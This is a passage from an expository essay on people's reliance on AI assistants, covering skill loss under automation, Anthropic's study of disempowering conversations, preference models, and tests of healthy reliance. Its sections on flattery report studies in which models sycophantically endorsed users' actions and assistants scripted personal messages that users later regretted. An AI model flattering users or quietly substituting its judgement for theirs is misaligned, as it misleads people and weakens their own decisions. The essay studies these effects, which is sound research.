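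This may still be a good decision. Nadia might spend the time she saves with customers and learn things no assistant could tell her. But it becomes a problem if her investors assume she has checked the plan. She can check the dates, the spelling and the budget's arithmetic, but judging whether the company should expand at all takes the kind of thinking she has stopped doing. Before asking for the plan, she could write half a page about what she would do, so that she at least has something to compare it with.

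### Checking work that one no longer does

Nadia's difficulty is common. People are supposed to check what AI produces, but they often learn and keep the skills for checking by doing the work themselves. The programmers who learned Trio with AI, for example, did worst on the debugging questions, which tested the skill they would need to check the AI's code.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to watch the system and take over when it fails. They usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before but have had less practice. Watching is hard too, because people can't pay close attention for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because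 their operators rarely get to practise.

Suppose a dosimetrist checks ten AI plans a day. If one plan in 20 has a serious error, she will see an error about every two days. If the system improves until only one plan in 1,000 has a serious error, she will see one about every five months. Patients are much safer with the better system, but she gets almost no practice at spotting its mistakes. A hospital could deal with this by planting errors in practice cases and checking whether she finds them.

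Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned before it arrived, and the next generation won't have them. Ehsan and colleagues saw signs of this in radiotherapy, where veterans seemed to know when to distrust RadPlan but less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex cases. Colonoscopy research has mostly left open whether people who train with AI learn the skills to work without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, notes that every trial measured detection with the AI on, and none tested the trainees later without it.

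Studies of older kinds of automation suggest that the loss of skill can be real. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which pilots who used automation largely kept their hand-flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. These are the skills a supervisor needs most. But Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite another aviation study in which manual flying skills declined as well, so it isn't safe to assume that hands-on skills will last without deliberate upkeep.

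### When the AI is better than the person checking it

As AI systems overtake experts, it is becoming less true that a skilled person would catch the AI's mistakes, as the discussion so far has assumed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from access to a system that was better at the task than they were. If their job had been to approve or overrule GPT-4's answers, they might well have made the answers worse. Current systems are much stronger than GPT-4, so this problem has probably grown.

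Experts can also go wrong by deferring to the AI. Sánchez describes another trial in which a model's bad advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works. It is hard to know when to overrule a system that is usually right, and general warnings about its limits don't seem to help enough.

Bainbridge anticipated part of this. She argued that if a computer makes better decisions than its operator, the operator can't check each one by working it out again and can only judge whether the results are broadly acceptable. Redoing the AI's work is therefore likely to become a less useful way to check it. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should concentrate on specifying what they want, verifying results and overseeing the system, but acknowledge that this change is barely visible yet in job data.

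The ability to specify a goal will probably stay important the longest. A program can confirm that every step of a mathematical proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the proof establishes the theorem they care about. An excellent radiotherapy plan is unsuitable for a patient who has to leave the country before it ends. Nadia doesn't need to forecast better than the assistant to know that she would rather keep the company small than risk her house.

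Another useful skill is testing a system by its results. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read with or without AI support. The researchers counted the cancers that came to light between screening rounds, including any that the readers had missed. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so the AI-supported readings were no worse. People can run this kind of check even if they can't read scans better than the AI. But doctors still have to confirm which women have cancer, and the check needs a comparison group, which will be harder to find once nobody works without AI.

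AI systems can also check each other, and this may catch many errors that people would miss. How much it helps depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each overlook one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both overlook only one error in 100. If they learned from similar data and overlook the same errors, the second system adds nothing, and one error in ten still gets through. People can't tell which is true from the systems' agreement alone, so someone has to test them on problems with known answers. In many fields, experts establish those answers.

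Not every professional needs to keep every old skill. A hospital might need a few dosimetrists who regularly plan by hand, so that they can build test cases, investigate disagreements between systems and treat urgent patients during a failure. The rest could let their manual planning skills fade, as long as the hospital stops counting their approval as an independent check.

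## Personal decisions handed to an assistant, and how users rate the result

When a user asks an assistant whether to leave a partner, no expert can establish the right answer, because it depends partly on what the user cares about.

Suppose Owen has a job offer in a city three hours from his father, who is getting frail. An assistant can work out his salary after tax and the train fare, but not how much he would mind missing Sunday lunch. Owen may not know this himself until he has spent a week imagining it. If he asks "Should I take it?" and gets a well-argued yes, he may accept without ever imagining it. The same can happen with messages to other people. Someone writing an apology has to decide what they are sorry for, but an assistant can produce a good apology before they have decided.

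Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compare these requests with older ways of handling uncertainty, such as visiting an oracle or tossing a coin. They cite research in which people's feelings about how a coin landed reflected what they had already wanted. If Owen's heart sank when he read "take it", the assistant's recommendation could likewise show him what he already wanted. But unlike a coin, the assistant might also give him five reasons, and he could dismiss his disappointment because of them.

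Some personal requests don't carry this risk. Someone who has already decided to miss a wedding and wants a polite way to say so has done the important thinking.

### How researchers classified 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of such requests is *Who's in Charge?*, by four researchers, two of them at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, to look for situational disempowerment. This happens when an assistant leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions that don't fit their values.

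Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them a wrong idea of which other jobs would suit them. It might lead them to put pay or titles above the creative work they care about more. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they might send it unchanged.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. A high rating does not mean that anyone was harmed.

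A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

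On 50 conversations that people had also rated, Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is good enough for broad patterns, but a one-level error can change a rating from mild to moderate, and several of the main results depend on that distinction. In a separate check, the first stage removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential.

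The scale for reliance and dependency had these four levels:

| Level | What the researchers looked for | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | The person manages normally without the AI | Someone confident in their work wants help preparing for a performance review |
| Mild | The person checks with the AI out of habit or feels uneasy without it, but still copes | A student revising for medical exams now finds it strange to study alone |
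| Moderate | The person struggles without the AI and takes most problems to it first | Someone comes back three times in a day about the same conflict with their boss |
| Severe | The person cannot function without the AI | Someone feels compelled to ask before choosing what to have for lunch |

The scale is based mainly on what happens when the AI is unavailable, so it comes fairly close to measuring dependence. Anthropic reports that about 1 conversation in 150 was mild on this scale, somewhat fewer than 1 in 450 were moderate, and 1 in 2,500 was severe.

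It is hard to estimate the number of dependent people from these figures. The researchers told the model to rely on what users explicitly said, so someone who panics whenever Claude is down but never mentions it would be rated "none". On the other hand, a person who asks about everything has many more conversations than an occasional user, so they have more chances to appear in the sample.

### How common the risky conversations were

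Anthropic's summary gives approximate rates for each kind of disempowerment potential:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. That would be about 76,000 conversations a day in a service that handles 100 million. Of the three types of problem, those involving actions had the fewest severe cases but the most mild and moderate ones. Quite a few people seem to hand over some personal decisions, but very few seem to hand over nearly all of them.

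*Who's in Charge?* reports that the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. It was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, someone seemed to have taken an action that they regretted or that didn't fit their values. In 0.048%, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it.

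The true numbers are probably much higher, because the researchers could detect regret only if the person voiced it in the same conversation, and most people who send a bad message don't go back to tell the assistant how it went. But cases are so rare that even a few classifier mistakes would affect the numbers, and the researchers had only a handful of known examples to check the classifier against.

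### Scripts and regret

The researchers used a model to group these conversations by similarity and summarise each group, so that they could see what the conversations had in common without reading them. The summaries contain illustrative phrases rather than exact quotations.

In one group, people asked Claude for romantic messages throughout a single conversation of 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis, told them how many hours to wait before sending, and estimated their chances. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, then returned to ask what to say next. Someone who does this for a month could reach a third date without learning whether they enjoy talking to the other person.

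Another summary covers about 50 cases in which people sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had damaged the relationship or been blocked.

Regret alone is weak evidence that the assistant did harm, since people also regret messages to their exes that they wrote themselves. A remark like "it wasn't me" is stronger evidence, because the user is complaining about whose words they were rather than how the other person replied.

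Users asked Claude "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and mostly accepted the answer. Claude rarely pushed its help on them. Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily giving up their judgement, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". In most conversations about actions or values, the problem stayed at about the same level throughout, as users brought one decision after another. Conversations that distorted beliefs were more likely to get worse as they went on, because users built new claims on each one that Claude confirmed.

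### Change over months

The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so the study could not detect a pattern spread across several chats. If someone opens a new chat every evening to ask one question about their marriage, each chat might be rated mild or none. After six months they would have asked about 180 questions, some of which they might once have answered for themselves.

The researchers compared different periods using more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. But the users were not necessarily the same people throughout, and the researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, in who used them, or in what people chose to rate.

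Cheng, Lam and colleagues provide better evidence on individuals. They analysed 140,834 messages from 52 people's ChatGPT and Claude histories, some going back to December 2022, and separated requests for a verdict, a decision or a script from requests for help in working something out. For example, a user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is requesting a verdict, while a user who asks what might make criticism fair or unfair still decides whether the manager was unfair.

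The odds that a given person's message on a personal matter asked for a verdict, decision or script rose by about 40% a year. Someone who asked for one of these in 50% of such messages would do so in about 58% a year later. The Claude.ai study could not have detected a shift this moderate, which resembles the drift from practical to emotional use. But the participants already used AI regularly for personal matters, and the assistants changed a great deal over the same years. These requests did not clearly increase as a share of everything people sent, partly because people asked for fewer ghost-written personal messages.

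Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most common type of personal request. Participants also tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own reasoning.

### Why low rates for software say little about skill

The low rate for software follows largely from how the researchers set up their ratings. They told the model to count purely technical help as harmless, along with most coursework. If Claude writes a student's entire science paper, the rating for actions is "none", but an ethics paper is rated "mild" because the topic involves values. They also told the model not to consider whether the person ought to be developing the skill.

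This is consistent with the researchers' view that losing a skill need not be disempowering. But it means they would have counted the programmers who had an assistant write all their Trio code as having no problem, despite their low quiz scores. The study therefore shows only that people hand over more value judgements and personal choices when they discuss relationships than when they discuss software, as one would expect. It can't show that relationships are the riskier subject for dependence in general.

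### Preference models

Whether assistants keep writing these scripts depends partly on how developers train them. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to give answers that people like, often by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people will prefer.

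In the usual version, the preference model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would choose the first:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A leads by one point. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher.

People normally compare an assistant's answers just after reading them. If Owen asks whether to take a job in another city, he may well prefer a reply that tells him to take it over one that asks what he would miss if he moved, because the first answers his question. If he moves and is miserable by spring, that outcome isn't added to the training data.

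Developers now also train assistants on examples generated from written descriptions of how the assistant should behave, in addition to these comparisons. But according to *Who's in Charge?*, human feedback still plays a central role.

### How users rated the conversations

Claude.ai users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Among the 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for beliefs, values and actions, and across different subjects.

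Conversations with signs that someone had taken an action they regretted received a share of thumbs-up well below average. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated above average, probably because most of those people still believed them. The researchers also report low ratings where people had apparently come to regret a value judgement, but this result is less certain because they found no clear examples of such cases while developing the classifier.

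The method partly explains the low ratings after regretted actions. The classifier often identified these cases by the regret users expressed, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Still, the result shows that approval can depend on when people give it. A user might click thumbs-up for a message to an ex, find the next day that the ex has blocked them, and never change the rating.

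The high ratings of the other flagged conversations are harder to explain away, but they don't show that people liked giving up the decision. They may have liked Claude's warmth, and might have been just as happy with a warm reply that left the choice to them. They had no such reply to compare it with, and they rated the whole conversation. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The researchers conclude only that if users noticed this kind of help and disliked it, the ratings would probably show it.

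### A test of one preference model

The researchers then tested whether a preference model would reward such answers. They used 360 invented conversations, selected from 3,600 because they were especially likely to produce disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering.

Their best-of-N test takes N of the replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. When N is 1, there is only one reply to keep, so the result is the assistant's ordinary behaviour. As N rises, the preference model has more influence over which reply is kept.

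Suppose each reply to a message has a 50% chance of being disempowering, and a preference model selects one reply from several. If the model always scored disempowering replies below the others, it would select a disempowering reply only when all of them were, which would happen about 1 time in 16 with four replies. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, it would select a disempowering reply half the time, regardless of the number of replies.

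The researchers used a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When the model had more replies to choose from, the share of disempowering replies among those it chose changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, since users' thumbs-up ratings might have suggested an increase. But it also means training with this preference model would do little to discourage such replies.

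The average could also be flat because the model scored disempowering replies higher for some messages and lower for others. Opus 4.5 was also an imperfect judge. It sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, or passed a reply because it added a phrase such as "but you know best" to otherwise identical advice.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they used ArmoRM, a publicly available preference model, to score four small language models they had retrained to give fewer verdicts and decisions. The versions that changed most got the lowest scores. One reason they suggest is that the retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which are less helpful in the moment. But retraining can also make a small model's answers worse in general, so the change in approach may not fully explain the low scores.

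They also asked 198 people to compare the original answers with the less directive ones. People preferred the less directive answer 46% of the time, but chose it 53% of the time when asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation. That 53% is too close to half to show a real preference, but the increase from 46% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). So what a preference model learns may depend on what developers ask people to judge.

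### Flattery and coming back for more

An assistant can also influence a personal decision by agreeing with the user too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged that the writer behaved badly, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

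In one of the paper's experiments, 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. Those who got the flattering version were more convinced they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

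That last figure, the main evidence for the word "dependence" in the title, measures willingness to return after one conversation. That doesn't show dependence, because people may want to return to something they could easily do without. The comparison was also uneven. The other version had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the gap may come from people disliking being told off.

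Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the flattering AI than among those with the neutral one. The group with the flattering AI was also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. Both effects are small. The change in preference appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a quick adjustment than a habit that builds week by week.

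In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering AI, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt that it understood them. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave objective advice. People chose after short conversations, so their choice was another measure of immediate approval.

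Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed the messages from the three-week study and found that people asked for verdicts, decisions or scripts in 5.4% of messages with the flattering AI, 5.5% with the challenging AI and 4.4% with the neutral one. Perhaps people make such requests more often when an assistant takes sides, even against them.

More recent figures suggest that flattery is still a problem for Claude on some subjects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* identified about 38,000 conversations, in a sample from March and April 2026, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. These rates are not comparable with the 51% from the Reddit test, which used different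 models and only cases where the writer was in the wrong.

### Incentives for developers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce flattery, because flattery makes people more likely to come back. Shi and colleagues argue more broadly that companies benefit from maximising what they can easily measure, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. None of these measures would distinguish a person who has learned to settle arguments with their partner unaided from a lost customer.

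The argument is plausible, but these papers don't show that any company chose to make its assistant more flattering for this reason. Companies also have an incentive to avoid flattery, since an assistant known for telling people what they want to hear is less useful for serious work. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined over successive generations of its models, which suggests developers can reduce it when they try.

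Less flattery would solve only part of the problem. A blunt assistant could tell Owen that he is being unfair to his father and still write his whole apology for him.

### Two explanations for the high ratings

*Who's in Charge?* offers two explanations for why people approve of conversations that might disempower them. Their short-term approval may not account for later costs, or they may have a robust wish to defer to someone else, which the ratings accurately reflect.

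The regretted messages support the first explanation, as do the reactions of the 52 people who donated their chat histories. After seeing a report on their own requests, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 planned to ask it for fewer verdicts and decisions. One wondered whether they were "taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT".

But 25 of the 52 said they used AI about the right amount, and 4 wanted to use it more. When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, the largest group, 24 people, wanted an equal balance between telling them what to do and helping them decide. The report's wording may also have encouraged some of the regret, because it contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of preferring the first.

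Deferring can be a considered choice. People follow the advice of doctors, priests and older sisters, often gladly, and *Who's in Charge?* says that deference is not necessarily a problem. One of the 52 participants described asking AI to make decisions during stressful periods and going back to working things out alone once life returned to normal, which seems sensible.

Both explanations could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times. The evidence for the first is a little stronger, because several results changed when people looked back or were asked about their longer-term interests. But much of that evidence comes from people who had already had a bad outcome or had just read a report on their own habits.

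A better test would be to ask a random sample of users to rate the same conversation again a month later. If approval usually fell, even among people for whom nothing had gone wrong, that would support the first explanation, while steady approval would support the second. The researchers would have to ask about both the result and the decision to delegate, because Owen could hate his new job and still be glad he let the assistant choose.

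## What separates healthy from unhealthy reliance

We can judge whether Owen's reliance on the assistant was healthy by asking five questions, which often lead to different conclusions. Is he later glad that he let it choose? Did he have good reason to trust it? Is he losing a skill he needs to run his own life? Could he stop using it without distress? If it disappeared, could he get his old abilities back in time?

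### Endorsement on reflection

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, describes how Claude should behave. It says that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

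Anthropic doesn't want Claude to resemble media that serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. But it also objects to paternalism, and wants Claude to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them. Judging reliance by whether users would endorse it on reflection leaves the standard to their own values, while giving less weight to what they want in the moment, such as the night before a deadline.

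The test works well for a wedding photographer who gets an assistant to write the booking form for her website. She wouldn't mind that she learned no programming from it, because she used the assistant to avoid having to learn. Marek, who has to maintain his code for two years, might mind learning nothing from an identical exchange.

### Why people's approval can mislead

People can't endorse a pattern they haven't noticed. Only 12 of the 52 people who donated their chat histories could name their own most common type of personal request. The charity worker would probably say she is happy to have an assistant write her funding applications, but she might be much less happy to learn that the same habit means she no longer works out what a project will cost.

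A deeper problem is that when people reflect on their dependence and approve of it, the dependence itself may have shaped their judgment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, in which people come to want only what they can get, without realising that they have adjusted. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning through experience what one likes.

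Suppose a novelist has let an assistant write her first drafts for three years and now finds drafting much harder than she used to. She may conclude that drafting was always the dull part and that the real craft lies in revision. She could be right, since plenty of novelists hate first drafts. But this belief is more comfortable now that drafting is hard for her, so her approval of the arrangement is weaker evidence that it is healthy than it would have been at the start.

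Elster suggests telling the difference by seeing what happens when the option becomes available again. An adaptive preference tends to reverse, while one based on experience tends to last. The novelist could draft by hand for a couple of months, until it no longer felt so difficult, and then decide whether to go back to the assistant. If she still preferred it, it would be hard to argue that her preference was mistaken.

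The comparison with the fox is inexact, because he cannot get the grapes at all, while she can still write a bad first draft slowly. But it does suggest that approval counts most when the person could easily work without the assistant. Approval is hardest to interpret when it comes from the people whose reliance is most worrying.

Approval can also come from the wrong person. The radiotherapy staff might be content to let their manual planning skills fade, but their patients would have an interest in that decision too.

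### Asking in advance, or with full information

One reply is to ask people before the habit forms, when dependence can't yet influence their answer. When the charity worker first opened the assistant, she could have written down which parts of her job she wanted to remain able to do.

But her earlier self also knew less. Many drivers who once swore they would never rely on satellite navigation are now glad they do, and it would be odd to hold them to their original view. A beginner may not know which parts of a skill are worth keeping. People's lives also change, and someone who vowed to write everything themselves may since have had children and have less time.

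Another reply is to ask what the person would want if they were fully informed. The philosopher Peter Railton has defended the general view that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want for them as they actually are. Here the information would include how much slower they had become at working without the assistant, what else they had stopped doing, and how other people in their position felt later.

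This works well for patterns that people haven't noticed, but much of the information it needs doesn't exist yet because long follow-up studies are lacking. It also only partly answers Elster. Facts can correct the novelist's beliefs about her drafting, but she still has to decide how much she cares, and three years with the assistant may have changed that.

John Christman, another philosopher, asks instead how a preference came about. In his view, roughly, a preference is a person's own if they wouldn't object to how it formed once they understood it. The novelist might be content with a preference she decided on after comparing both ways of working, but object to one she drifted into over several hundred tired evenings. This seems a useful addition, but it can't settle much alone, because most people's tastes came about by accident and that doesn't bother them.

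These replies support asking people about their AI use only after they have seen a record of what they delegated, compared it with what they wanted at the outset, and spent some time without the assistant. A single survey question such as "Are you happy with how you use AI?" is not enough. Few users will ever take all these steps, so in most cases somebody has to guess what they would conclude.

### How OpenAI treats dependence

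OpenAI addresses this guessing in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

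The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also uses the phrase "on reflection". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on users who might regret sending an angry email once they had thought about it. OpenAI wants GPT to raise such considerations where appropriate and help the user think, but GPT may not predict what the user will finally choose and act as though the user had already chosen it.

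This restriction on the word "would" in Anthropic's test is sensible, because a guess about what a stranger would endorse could justify almost anything, from writing their whole essay to refusing to help until they have tried it themselves. Anthropic has a similar safeguard, since Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but OpenAI states the danger more directly.

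The two companies differ more over what they want for the user. Anthropic's test requires only that the user would approve of the reliance, whereas OpenAI's aim of strengthening people's ability to act for themselves could require more. The photographer with the new booking form is no better at programming but is better able to run her business, so whether her reliance meets that aim depends on which ability counts. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so she can probably avoid the question.

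OpenAI has been more specific about emotional dependence. An earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) included a section intended to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's principles for users under 18, which it previewed with the American Psychological Association, call for encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further clarification in August about how models should relate to teenagers.

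These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges, in a remark Constantin quotes, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### Trust that responds to reliability

Askell and Carlsmith offer a separate standard for information and advice. People depend on doctors, encyclopaedias and other sources without being able to check most of what they learn from them. They consider this healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust depends on its reliability. Someone who trusts an encyclopaedia should have good reason to expect it to be accurate, and should stop trusting it if that changes.

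This still allows someone to have no relevant skill, because nobody can check everything and most people's knowledge of medicine, history or the weather comes from others.

A cook might ask an assistant about oven temperatures and wild mushrooms. If the temperatures are wrong, the cakes will burn and the cook will soon trust the assistant less. If an answer about mushrooms is wrong, the cook may not find out until someone is poisoned. The cook may feel equally confident in both kinds of answer, but only the trust in the temperatures depends on how reliable the answers are.

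People can adjust their reliance to an assistant's reliability by checking only a small share of its answers. Suppose someone asks ten questions a day and properly checks one answer in 20. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 10%, they will find an error about every 20 days instead of every 200. They would probably notice within a couple of months that something had changed, while a person who checks nothing could go for years without noticing.

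Other people can also do the checking. A reader doesn't need to test an encyclopaedia if scholars test it and newspapers report what they find. This makes the standard easier for one person to meet but harder for a whole society, because the arrangement fails if everyone assumes somebody else is checking. Askell and Carlsmith raise the related concern that Claude, because it talks to so many people, could make their views more alike. This is partly why they want it to encourage independent thinking.

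The test is less useful when the source deserves all the trust it gets. The bookkeeper with the flawless spreadsheet passes despite being unable to do the accounts by hand. The test also gives little guidance on questions whose answers depend on the person asking, such as whether to have children, because nobody can measure how often an assistant is right about them.

### The sextant and the satellite

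According to *Who's in Charge?*, losing a skill disempowers people only when they need that skill to perceive the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on their values. In the paper's example, someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining access to GPS is not disempowered.

The reasoning depends on the view that people must discover their values for themselves. On this view, an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for someone's can disempower them even if the judgement is good. A ship's position is the same whether the navigator uses a sextant or a satellite, but Owen finds out how much he would mind leaving his father partly by thinking about it.

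This explains why few people regret losing the ability to do long division, and why it would be bad for someone to become unable to tell what they want without asking an assistant, even if the assistant always guessed correctly.

The boundary is hard to draw, though, because one can argue that almost any skill helps people see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who has forgotten how percentages work may misunderstand a news report about cancer risk. A programmer's skills seem closer to celestial navigation, but if he supports his family with them, he may need them to act on his values.

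Losing the ability to navigate by the stars is also more serious for some people than for others. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. The loss matters little to a weekend sailor, but it could matter a great deal to a naval officer if GPS failed.

People can also be disempowered without losing any skill. *Who's in Charge?* describes someone who cares about a forest but has no time to write to the planners, so they ask an AI to draft the comment. If the draft misstates their position, their action no longer fits their values, even though they could have written a good comment themselves. The researchers add that such episodes can compound, because each one helps to create the situation the person faces in the next decision. A person could therefore end up in a life that doesn't suit them.

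### Stopping without distress

Another approach, taken from addiction research, is to ask whether the person can stop. Reliance looks unhealthy if stopping would cause distress or leave them unable to function. OpenAI uses a similar idea for emotional reliance, which it defines, according to Search Engine Journal, as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Askell and Carlsmith likewise want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it is good for them and not because they feel compelled to.

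This test is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide what a good life looks like. Someone who feels compelled to ask an assistant what to have for lunch has a problem whatever their values are, and they can check for that compulsion by leaving their phone at home.

Judging reliance by how badly someone would cope without a tool can be unfair to people who rely on it for good reasons. A man with severe dyslexia may use an assistant for every email at work. Without it he would be anxious and much less effective, as many people would be without their glasses. But the assistant has widened what he can do, and it would be strange to call his use unhealthy just because losing it would hurt.

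People who can calmly stop using an assistant may still rely on it in an unhealthy way. Most of the young adults who described themselves as dependent said they could bear to lose access, though some thought their skills were fading. An untroubled week without the assistant shows that a person isn't attached to it, but it shows little about what they can still do if nothing difficult came up.

Measuring progress is difficult too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on an update for sensitive conversations, and reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. That is a large improvement in what the model writes, but OpenAI would have to follow users to find out how many became less attached.

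### Getting the ability back in time

The last test comes from older research on automation, where the main worry was that operators would have to take over from a failing machine. People can afford to lose a skill if they could recover it before they needed it. Put roughly, this requires that

time to relearn < warning before the tool goes + time the task can wait

Someone who has an assistant prepare their tax return in May has most of a year to relearn how to do it, or to hire an accountant, before the next one is due. A developer whose service crashes at three in the morning has perhaps 20 minutes to fix it. If the assistant is down as well, being able to relearn the code in a month won't help him.

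This test identifies an important feature of dependence that measuring approval or distress would miss. A person may be happy with their reliance and calm about losing the tool because they have never considered when they might lose it. In the worked example of a year's gradual delegation, regaining the lost skill took 15 months, and hardly any service gives that much notice before it ends.

Applied strictly, though, the test would class most everyday reliance in modern life as unhealthy. Few people could learn to grow their own food before they starved, but nobody thinks they should give up supermarkets, because if one shop closes they can go to another. A fairer test is whether the person could regain the ability or find a substitute in time. Users of one AI assistant can usually switch to another, which makes many kinds of reliance safer than a removal experiment might suggest. However,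 the substitute has to be good enough and available when it is needed, and a wider internet failure could cut off all the assistants at once.

### The extended mind

Some philosophers would object to testing people without their tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook with the information he needs. He looks up the address in it and sets off too.

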